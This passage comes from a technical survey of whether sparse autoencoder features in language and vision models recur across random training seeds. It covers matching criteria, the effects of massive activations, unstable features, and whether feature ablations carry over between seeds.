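Both rules assume that the two SAEs were trained on the same model. The blog post *Features of SAEs are universal* compares nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. Applying an SAE trained on one of these models directly to another gave extremely poor reconstructions, which the post attributes to an unknown rotation between the models' residual streams.

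### When direction and activity disagree

Another way to compare features is to run both SAEs on the same text and correlate their activations over the tokens $t$:

$$r_{ij} = \operatorname{corr}_t\big(f_i(x_t),\, f'_j(x_t)\big) .$$

Two features can point the same way and still fire on different tokens, or fire on the same tokens and point different ways.

Suppose two SAEs each have a feature for words that start with L, with nearly identical decoder directions, but only the first SAE also has a feature for "lion". In the first SAE, the "lion" feature may already cover the first letter, so the general feature does not fire on "lion" (an effect called absorption), while the second SAE's general feature does. Matching by direction would treat the two general features as the same, but if "lion" appears often in a test, they would give different columns in a join.

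*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports 62 features in one Llama-3.1-8B SAE that fire almost exclusively on the marker that opens every text. Only 3 per cent had a counterpart with a closely matching direction in an SAE from another seed, even though SAEs from every seed need features that fire on that marker.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training raises the agreement between decoder directions across seeds, but agreement in activations lags behind.

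The right measure of agreement depends on the claim. Association and prediction use only the activations, so a replacement feature has to fire on the same items. Matching features by decoder direction alone doesn't show that an association will hold for the replacement. Ablation and steering use the decoder direction as well as the activations.

### Nine SAEs on one layer

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. An MLP is the sublayer that contains a layer's neurons, and its output is added to the residual stream. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the model's training text, in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their seed, which set their starting weights.

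A feature counted as shared only if two one-to-one matchings, one of encoder vectors and one of decoder vectors, gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. By this rule, the first two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. The matched pairs formed two clusters, one of closely similar features and one of largely unrelated features, which makes a single cut-off easier to defend. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same fraction.

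A blog post from EleutherAI, the research group both authors belong to, gives about 53 per cent for the same kind of comparison, so the exact number shouldn't carry much weight. For an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in the much larger Llama 3 8B, the share was only 30 per cent.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M to test whether each SAE finds a random portion of one larger set of features, in which case training with a few more seeds would reveal the rest. Across all nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

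If every feature had the same 58 per cent chance of going unmatched each time, only

$$0.58^8 \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 per cent, would miss all eight. The features must therefore differ greatly, with some turning up almost every time and others almost never. (This is why Gerasimov and colleagues estimate a separate reappearance probability for each feature.) Paulo and Belrose also found that the decline with more seeds fits a curve that levels off above zero better than one that keeps falling, although nine SAEs are not many from which to extrapolate.

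The features that fired most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest tended to have none. But many unmatched features fired more often than those with counterparts in all eight.

Many of the unmatched features are interpretable rather than noise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a label for each feature, then use the label to guess which of 200 passages activate the feature. Half of the passages do, so random guessing would give a score of 0.5. The average score was 0.72. Features found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many found in only one SAE also scored well. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine of 0.10 and a label about single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair to show the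 contrast, so it isn't typical, but a join could easily select a feature like this in a test of legal questions.

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, as did SAEs with a higher $k$. Longer training increased the overlap. Overlap was about the same across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, since absorption gets worse with longer training while overlap improves.

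The effect of size weakens the hope that a big enough dictionary would contain every feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

### The residual stream

Most of these SAEs were trained on MLP outputs, while most work linking behaviour to features uses the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose compared the two in three small models. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia, SAEs trained on the residual stream shared fewer features across seeds than SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

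In a broader test, Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer's residual stream in ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, with four features per dimension and 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the nearest one in the other SAE. On average, a pair of SAEs shared between 47 and 66 per cent of their features, depending on the model.

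These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the matching rule is looser because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries are much smaller. The Llama-3.1-8B dictionary has 16,384 features, an eighth as many as the dictionary in which Paulo and Belrose found 30 per cent agreement. Training also used less text, with about 16 passes over 5 million tokens of Wikipedia, which may have lowered the agreement.

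Delisle and Tan usually changed the order of the training data between seeds, as well as the starting weights. The order seems to matter little. When they fixed it for GPT-2, five SAEs shared 45.8 per cent of their features, compared with 46.6 per cent when the order varied.

### Why ReLU dictionaries agree more

Earlier studies found far more agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite two on GPT-2, by Braun and colleagues and by Leask and colleagues, in which more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Those SAEs had fewer features and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. When Paulo and Belrose trained both kinds on GPT-2, the SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more between seeds, even at the same level of sparsity.

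Delisle and Tan isolated the effect of training method by holding dictionary size and data fixed. Across eight models, TopK SAEs shared 47 to 67 per cent of their features between seeds, while ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared 71 to 84 per cent. Both had about 60 features active per token. The ReLU SAEs shared more in every model, by 14 to 29 percentage points. Training method therefore explains a large part of the difference from the earlier studies, and dictionary size probably explains much of the rest.

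Paulo and Belrose say that SAE training has many local optima, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. They suspect that TopK makes this worse because its output jumps whenever a feature enters or leaves the top $k$. Unlike an SAE trained with an L1 penalty, a TopK SAE is not penalized for large activations, so it has more equally good ways to reconstruct the same vector.

Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on Pythia-1.4B and compared two seeds. A penalty weight of 1 raised sharing from 62.5 to 79.4 per cent with little loss in reconstruction. A weight of 10 raised it to 92.8 per cent but made the SAEs worse. Only about 8 features were active per token instead of 64, and the unexplained variance outside one dominant direction rose from 23 to 54 per cent.

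Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about TopK in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. After matching features one to one, they report an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on language model activations. This average is not the share of features above a cut-off. If close counterparts had a cosine of 0.95 and all other pairs 0.35, an average of 0.80 would mean that 75 per cent of the features were shared. With other cosine values, the share could be lower.

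They also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If each data point is a combination of at most $k$ true features, and no two such combinations give the same vector, then enough data determines the features uniquely, apart from their order and scale. A TopK SAE that used the right $k$ and reconstructed the data perfectly would have to recover them. On artificial data with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs of the right size scored 0.97 against the true features, and ReLU SAEs scored 0.63.

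The theorem needs an enormous amount of data. The set of examples it relies on has

$$k \binom{M}{k}^2$$

members for a dictionary of $M$ features. With $M = 16$ and $k = 3$ that is 940,800, already more than the 50,000 examples in the experiment, which worked anyway. For a GPT-2 dictionary of 3,072 features with $k = 64$, it is more than $10^{260}$. Real SAEs also leave some error, and nobody knows the right $k$ or how many true features there are. Song and colleagues themselves treat high agreement on real models as evidence of approximate consistency, without a guarantee.

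Their other artificial experiments help explain why large dictionaries disagree. With 160 features for 80 true ones, an SAE scored 0.95 against the truth, but two SAEs scored only 0.77 against each other. Both had found nearly all the true features, but they used their spare features differently. With 80 features for 800 true ones, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60. A missing counterpart can therefore mean that the dictionary has more features than it needs or too few, and comparing seeds doesn't show which.

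The ranking of TopK and ReLU may also depend on the kind of model. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared SAEs on DINOv2, a vision model, at roughly 30 active features. The average one-to-one similarity between seeds was 0.88 for TopK and 0.75 for ReLU, the reverse of the ranking Paulo and Belrose found in GPT-2.

The public SAE used in the GPT-2 failure audit was trained with an L1 penalty, which favours agreement across seeds. But it has eight times as many features as Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries, which makes agreement less likely.

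### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Training several SAEs from scratch takes a lot of compute. Public SAEs can be used instead, but only if they started from different random seeds. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for the Gemma 2 models, covers every layer, but Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that all its SAEs started from the same seed.

Starting two SAEs of the same size from identical weights could produce matches that have nothing to do with the model. Feature 512, for example, would begin with the same direction in both. Training moves it, but a feature that rarely fires receives few updates and may stay close to where it began. The two SAEs would then have a pair of nearly identical directions even if the model's activations did not tend to lie along that direction. With separate seeds, two features can become similar only through something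 in the data or the model.

Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, with SAEs that shared a seed. Paulo and Belrose, who learned of the shared seed through personal communication, think the good matches probably depend on it. They did not measure how much it inflates the agreement. One could do so by training one more SAE on one of the layers from a new seed and checking how much the agreement falls.

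Their remark applies to the SAEs for Gemma 2, so it doesn't establish how Google initialised the later Gemma Scope 2 collection, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues used in their multiple-choice audit.

### Agreement by chance

Even two dictionaries of random directions will agree to some extent, because the comparison pairs each feature with its closest match among thousands. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small or Pythia 160M. The closest of 32,768 random candidates is typically about four standard deviations above the mean, a cosine of roughly 0.15.

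An average similarity of 0.15 would therefore be no evidence of agreement in this setting. Random directions are very unlikely to reach the 0.7 threshold, which is more than 19 standard deviations from zero. Chance similarities are higher in a space with fewer dimensions. In Song and colleagues' 8-dimensional space, the closest of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with a given feature. One-to-one matching lowers this somewhat, but much of the ReLU SAEs' score of 0.63 may still be due to chance.

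In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived the chance level for the average nearest-neighbour cosine and found that it matches the measured similarity of random dictionaries to within 0.03 per cent. Liu then tracked agreement between seeds during SAE training. The first test used a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, whose activations have 128 dimensions. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but by then the SAEs agreed no better than random dictionaries. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance.

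On a late layer of Pythia-410M, SAEs of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance after enough training. These multiples are hard to compare between models because a cosine can't exceed 1. In the small transformer, where chance is about 0.30, even identical dictionaries would score only about 3.3 times chance.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same delay. With limited training, reconstruction can seem to have converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5 per cent of the random level. The two papers are so alike that they may not be independent evidence, but Paulo and Belrose's finding that longer training increases overlap fits both.

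So if a researcher stops training when the loss flattens, many of the dictionary's features may depend on its starting weights. A low loss doesn't show that the SAE has found the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs trained on artificial data with known features recovered only 9 per cent of those features while explaining 71 per cent of the variance.

Training tricks can also raise agreement temporarily. Many SAE recipes restart features that have stopped firing. In the small transformer, this raised agreement between seeds to 0.888 at epoch 10, but agreement later fell below the level reached without restarts. Someone who measured agreement only at epoch 10 would have wrongly concluded that restarts made the dictionary stable.

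### Very large activations

In many transformers, a few dimensions of the residual stream take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of the text. Early MLPs write these massive activations, and later attention heads direct attention to the tokens that carry them. As a result, one direction, the first principal component (PC1), can account for most of the variance in the residual stream. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance.

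An SAE has to rebuild this component, and TopK lets it do so in endlessly many ways. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and suppose a token's vector is $a\,v$ with $a > 0$. One feature that points along $v$ with activation $a$ would be enough. But so would two features that lean to either side of it:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u, \qquad \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-) = a\,v,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. The sideways parts cancel and the reconstruction is perfect. An SAE from another seed may lean along a different perpendicular direction $u'$, and the cosine between its features and the first SAE's is then $\cos^2\theta$. With $\theta = 60°$ this is 0.25, so no feature in one SAE matches any in the other, although both SAEs do the same job equally well.

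At 60 degrees, each of these features has activation $a$. If we ablate $d_+$, nothing cancels the sideways part of $d_-$, and the reconstruction gains an error of about $0.87a$ along $u$, a direction in which the original vector has no component. Because $a$ is very large, the ablation will make it seem that the model relies heavily on the feature.

Delisle and Tan found this pattern in real SAEs. They ranked features by how much the model's next-token predictions worsened when they set the feature to zero, and checked how many of the top 50 had a counterpart in an SAE from another seed. For some SAEs they also used a correction they call bypass, which removes the PC1 component before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. A simpler correction keeps the original SAE and excludes from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more.

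| Model | Variance along PC1 | Whole dictionary shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50, PC1-aligned features left out | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
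| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This is surprising because features that matter more to the model should be easier to find again. The result is due to a group of 38 to 106 features per model, about 1 per cent of the dictionary, whose directions partly align with the first principal component (PC1). At most 2.6 per cent of these features recurred across seeds.

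To check the explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top feature's contribution, leaving PC1 intact. This reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage in four of the affected models. If the explanation is right, an L1 penalty should also help, because the two leaning features need a total activation of $2a$, while a single aligned feature needs only $a$. Adding the penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

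The choice of edit also affects how many features are shared. When Delisle and Tan replaced each non-zero activation with another of the same feature's positive values instead of zero, 83 per cent of the top 50 features in GPT-2 were shared without any correction. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change brought sharing to only 27.5 per cent.

Massive activations also distort explained variance. The Qwen SAEs recovered 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, total explained variance understates the error on everything else by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$, or nearly 900 here.

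For a join, the easiest precaution is to leave out the first token. When Delisle and Tan ignored it in ranking the GPT-2 features, the proportion of the top 50 that were shared rose from 5.5 to 70 per cent without any retraining. This doesn't work for every model. Leaving out the first position cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, so researchers using Qwen-2.5-7B have to check each feature's alignment with PC1.

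These corrections change which features rank highest, but they do not make the dictionaries as a whole agree. With or without bypass, SAEs from different seeds shared only 44 to 68 per cent of their features.

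## Recurrence: whether the features that vary by seed matter to behaviour

When a feature has no counterpart in a retrained SAE, a link between behaviour and internal activity that relied on it may still hold. The feature may have had little to do with the behaviour, or the new SAE may represent the same information with other features. If the link depended on a feature that only one SAE happened to learn, it is unreliable. The share of features that two SAEs have in common can't distinguish between these cases.

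### How often each feature comes back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$. All of them saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. The researchers picked one SAE as an anchor and estimated, for each of its features, the probability that an SAE from another seed contains a close counterpart:

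$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j\; d_i \cdot d_j^{(s)} \ge 0.7\right], \qquad N = 95 .$$

$d_i$ is the decoder direction of anchor feature $i$, and $d_j^{(s)}$ is that of feature $j$ in SAE $s$. All directions have length one, so the dot product is their cosine similarity. The bracket equals 1 if at least one feature of SAE $s$ has a similarity of 0.7 or more with anchor feature $i$, and $\hat p_i$ is the share of the 95 other SAEs in which that happens. The rule does not use the encoder and allows several features to share a counterpart, but requiring one-to-one pairs gave almost the same set of matched features.

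The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues classed 52 per cent of the features as stable, meaning a probability of at least 0.95, and 10 per cent as unstable, meaning at most 0.05. The other 38 per cent must average roughly 0.6 to give the overall mean. In a separate comparison of models, they report 45 and 8 per cent for the same layer and dictionary size, so differences of a few points between settings mean little.

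As the researchers increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features fell at first and then levelled off near 8 per cent. Training on ten times as much data as in the main experiment removed only about a fifth of the unstable features. The stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens.

The proportions also vary widely between models and layers. In SAEs with 16,384 features, 0.5 to 4.2 per cent of features were unstable in three layers of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 22 per cent in layer 4 of GPT-2. The highest proportion was 47 per cent, in an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

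### Why 0.75 and 30 per cent do not conflict

The mean reappearance probability is a shared fraction averaged over 95 other SAEs, so it is the same kind of quantity as the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B. The GPT-2 figure is higher, but the two results come from different models and different places in the network, and three other differences favour, or could favour, a higher figure for GPT-2.

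Dictionary size is one factor in how many features recur across seeds. The Llama SAE had eight times as many features. In one set of SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match across seeds fell from 91.8 per cent with 512 features to 87.0 per cent with 4,096 and 54.5 per cent with 32,768, although the largest SAE also had twice as many active features per token. But in layer 4 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer unstable features in larger dictionaries.

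The Llama comparison also used the stricter matching rule, which includes the encoder vectors and can greatly reduce the share of features that match. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that 48 per cent of features matched when only the decoder vectors were compared, but only 1.7 per cent matched under the stricter rule. The difference was much smaller in the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared, so the rule probably explains only part of the gap.

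Agreement between SAEs also depends on the amount of training data. Delisle and Tan found less agreement on GPT-2, even with smaller dictionaries, after training on 5 million different tokens instead of a billion. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. By a strict matching rule, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2 per cent of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29 per cent.

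Readers can't use either figure from the literature to judge how reproducible a particular join is. They need a figure from SAEs of the same size and type as the one used in the join, trained on the same layer with a similar amount of data.

### What the unstable features respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model label the features of the anchor SAE and kept the labels that predicted activity well on new text. Unstable features mostly responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their labels and 11.3 per cent of the labels for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 per cent respectively. One unstable feature responded to words that begin with "Tor", and one stable feature responded to "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 sorted stable from unstable features with 88 per cent accuracy using only the labels.

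Unstable features also fire less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent. At those rates, about 38 of the 64 features active on a typical token are stable and 3 are unstable.

To find out how much each group contributes, the researchers removed randomly chosen features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result in place of the residual vector and measured how well GPT-2 predicted the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in activity. Removing the stable features still did far more damage, both to explained variance and to the model's predictions. (The dictionary has only about 1,600 unstable features, so the comparison can include at most 400 stable ones, less than 5 per cent of that group.)

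This is roughly what one should expect from how SAEs are trained. The loss penalises reconstruction error, so SAEs from nearly every seed should learn any direction that greatly reduces that error. The directions that differ between seeds will mostly be those that have little effect on the loss.

### Whether a small effect on loss means a small effect on behaviour

The masking test averages over all tokens in ordinary text, while a behavioural test uses prompts chosen to bring out a particular behaviour. The masking result therefore doesn't establish that a join can safely ignore unstable features.

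Suppose an unstable feature is active on one token in 10,000, and removing it there raises the loss by 3, which makes the correct token about 20 times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.0003, too little to notice in a masking experiment. But the feature could determine nearly every answer on a test made up of prompts where it is active.

The masking test shows that most unstable features do not matter this much. If all 1,600 did, and they were active on different tokens, removing them together would raise the average loss by about 0.5, which would be hard to miss. The result therefore limits their average importance, but a few could still be very important in rare circumstances.

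Joins are likely to pick out unstable features, because the researcher searches the whole dictionary for the features most closely linked to an outcome. The features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected for their multiple-choice interventions were mostly very rare. In the GPT-2 audit, failure depended largely on the word "keys", and unstable features typically respond to a particular word or fragment. An evaluator who studies refusals triggered by one drug name, or errors on one legal abbreviation, will be looking for the same kind of feature.

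Masking can also understate what a group of features does if other features carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant persona in language models, avoids ablation partly for this reason. Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable features but kept almost all the stable ones, so any information the two groups share remained available to the model.

Features that are stable across seeds do not necessarily matter to behaviour either. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version of it fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They used crosscoders, SAE variants that learn one dictionary for both models, to look for features specific to one of the two. The features they found passed a test of reproducibility across seeds. But when they ablated these features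 on 100 paired examples, they found no effect on the task beyond that of random edits of the same size.

In a workshop abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend cross-seed stability as a "practical faithfulness filter". This seems reasonable for general descriptions of what an SAE has learned. But when linking features to a behaviour, filtering before the search for relevant features could remove the one rare feature behind a rare behaviour and keep thousands of stable, unrelated ones. It would be safer to search the full dictionary and report the reappearance probability of each feature found.

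### The same subspace with different features

An unstable feature's direction need not be missing from the other dictionaries. Each SAE may have covered the same region of activation space with a different set of directions. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions the decoder directions in each group occupy, using the effective rank:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l} .$$

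The $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the directions. If the directions spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the effective rank is $m$, and it falls as they concentrate in fewer dimensions. For groups of equal size, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable features (65 per cent of the residual stream's 768 dimensions) and about 620 for stable ones (81 per cent).

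Unstable features lie in similar regions across seeds. The main axes of one SAE's unstable features describe a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own axes do. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions. It reached an F1 score of about 0.73 for features that never reappeared, and scored nearly the same on an SAE from another seed. Something about these regions of the residual stream therefore makes features there hard to reproduce, whatever the seed.

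"Lower-rank" is a relative term here. A random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains, on average, 65 per cent of the squared length of any direction. Subspaces this large are guaranteed to agree to some extent, so comparisons that use only the first few axes are more informative.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how the pattern can arise. They made 100 true features in a space of 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 unconfined features almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time. Two coordinates can locate any point in a plane, so many different sets of directions can describe the same activity there. The features learned for the plane still occupied subspaces that were more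 similar across seeds than chance would produce.

The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model comes from a crowded region like this. They did find that stability depends on what the language model has learned. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, and unstable ones dominated over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Automatically generated labels could still score well on the random model, so a convincing label is no evidence that another seed would produce the same feature.

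### A join that survives while its features do not

Three dimensions are enough to show how a join can outlast its features. Suppose that the first SAE's decoder directions are the coordinate axes, $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and the second SAE's are

$$b_1 = \tfrac13(2,\,2,\,-1), \qquad b_2 = \tfrac13(2,\,-1,\,2), \qquad b_3 = \tfrac13(-1,\,2,\,2).$$

The vectors in the second set are also perpendicular to each other and of unit length, so both dictionaries span the whole space. But every cosine between the two sets is $2/3$ or $-1/3$, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so by that threshold the SAEs share no features.

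Let the activation vector be $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$, with independent coordinates of equal variance, and suppose for now that each feature's activation is just the dot product of its direction with $x$. The behavioural score happens to equal $x_1$. In the first SAE, one feature correlates perfectly with the score. In the second, the activations are $g_j = b_j \cdot x$, and their correlations with the score are $2/3$, $2/3$ and $-1/3$. A researcher who looked only for the best single feature would think that more than half of the relationship had disappeared, since a correlation of $2/3$ explains only $4/9$ of the variance. But a linear probe that uses all three features recovers the score exactly:

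$$x_1 = \tfrac23\,g_1 + \tfrac23\,g_2 - \tfrac13\,g_3 .$$

The prediction still holds, but the single-feature association weakens, and the effect of ablation changes more. Removing $e_1$ from the first SAE's reconstruction deletes $x_1$ and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Removing $b_1$ changes the first coordinate to $(5x_1 - 4x_2 + 2x_3)/9$, so more than half of $x_1$ remains, mixed with parts of the other two. It also changes the second and third coordinates.

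Real SAE activations can't be negative. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution and a ReLU sets negative activations to zero, the best single correlation falls from 1 to 0.86 in the first SAE and from 0.67 to 0.57 in the second. A linear probe on all three features now correlates 0.86 with the score in *both* SAEs. The ReLU discards information about negative values, but in this case it discards the same amount from each dictionary. (To reconstruct the negative values too, each SAE would need a second feature pointing the opposite way along each line.)

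Sparsity makes a bigger difference, because it makes the training objective favour one set of directions. Suppose that the coordinates are never negative and only one is active at a time. The first SAE represents $(1,0,0)$ exactly with one feature. In the second, the activations before the ReLU are $2/3$, $2/3$ and $-1/3$. The ReLU sets the last to zero, so the reconstruction is $(8/9,\,2/9,\,2/9)$. The second SAE therefore uses two features and still has a squared error of $1/9$ of the input's squared length. An L1 penalty also favours the first SAE, whose activations sum to 1 instead of $4/3$. SAEs trained on such data should therefore learn the axes whatever the seed. The directions they learn become arbitrary where several properties are often active together or share too few dimensions, as in the artificial plane.

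Ghosh and colleagues provide some evidence that SAEs can give similar results even when their features don't match. Their SAEs trained on 5 million tokens shared very few features with the reference SAE trained on 500 million, but the best single feature for a concept classified text about equally well in both. Ablating the features associated with one category of text also affected that category about as selectively in both. Results varied more on other intervention tests, especially one for removing the model's knowledge of a subject. The SAEs differed in the amount of training data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the seed.

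*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) has a similar result for steering vectors, which it breaks into several parts, each with its own meaning. With a different random seed, the parts covered broadly the same topics, such as hacking and explosives, but their number and level of detail changed. Steering in the earlier layers still made both models easier to jailbreak.

If a probe over the full dictionary still works when the SAE is retrained with a new seed, the result is reassuring but weak evidence. A probe on the raw residual stream would pass the same test, because it doesn't depend on the SAE. The researcher also loses the reason for using an SAE, which is to get a short list of named features that someone else could find again.

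### Repeating an intervention on a second seed

No published study appears to have repeated a full analysis linking a language model's behaviour to SAE features with a second SAE trained from another seed. Two known studies have compared interventions on matched features across seeds. One is *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders* (2026), an anonymous manuscript under review. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, it compares ways of matching features and tests the matches by ablating features and substituting one for another, but they do not report its results.

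The other study, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026), uses DINOv2 and SigLIP, two transformers that turn an image into a set of vectors. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and paired every sampled feature with its one-to-one match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

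Li then ablated each feature and, separately, its match, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. If $\delta$ is the change from ablating the original feature and $\delta'$ the change from ablating its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images that played no part in training the SAEs. An ablation carries over if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is no more than half the size of the original effect.

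| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 | Ablation carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

These successes are not artifacts of the method. When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. None passed either when the second SAE's decoder directions were random and kept fixed during training.

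Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with such cosines failed, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2. The arithmetic explains why the usual threshold is too lenient for interventions. At the layer where the edit takes place, the error equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations over all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the two are equally strong, the error is at most 0.25 only when $c\rho$ is at least 0.875. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has an error of 0.6 even if its activations are identical.

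Li found that this error at the edited layer predicts the result at the output, with 23 to 34 mistakes among 2,560 pairs. At layer 6 of DINOv2, computing the error added 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers took 1.08 seconds. A researcher could therefore screen every match this way and keep the full test for edits that matter.

Li also tried replacing a missing feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE. For pairs with at least one cosine of 0.7 or below, this worked in at most 11 cases in any setting. This result does not rule out shared subspaces, because replacement also fails in the three-dimensional example. Ablating $b_1$ in place of $e_1$ has an error of $10/9$, which is worse than making no edit. The best weighted combination, with weights of $4/9$, $4/9$ and $1/9$, still has an error of 0.59. Each feature's contribution points along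 its own direction, and no choice of weights makes the sum equal to $x_1$ along the first axis. To reproduce the edit, the researcher would have to estimate $x_1$ with a probe over all three features and subtract it along $e_1$, which is not the direction of any single feature in the second SAE.

We don't know how far these percentages apply to language models. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, or about a million token vectors for DINOv2, and agreement might improve with more data. The test also compares whole output vectors. A behavioural score might stay the same when the vectors differ, or change when they are close.

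*Beyond Task Success* (2026), a robotics study, comes close to testing whether the link between features and behaviour recurs across seeds. It trained SAEs from five seeds on the activations of two robot-control models and plotted features over one attempt at a task. Similar patterns appeared in all five, such as features that switched on when the robot began to handle an object. But the plots show the five most stable features, so some of the agreement comes from how the features were selected. The study also leaves out the most important comparison, which is whether features from different seeds predict the same successes and failures.

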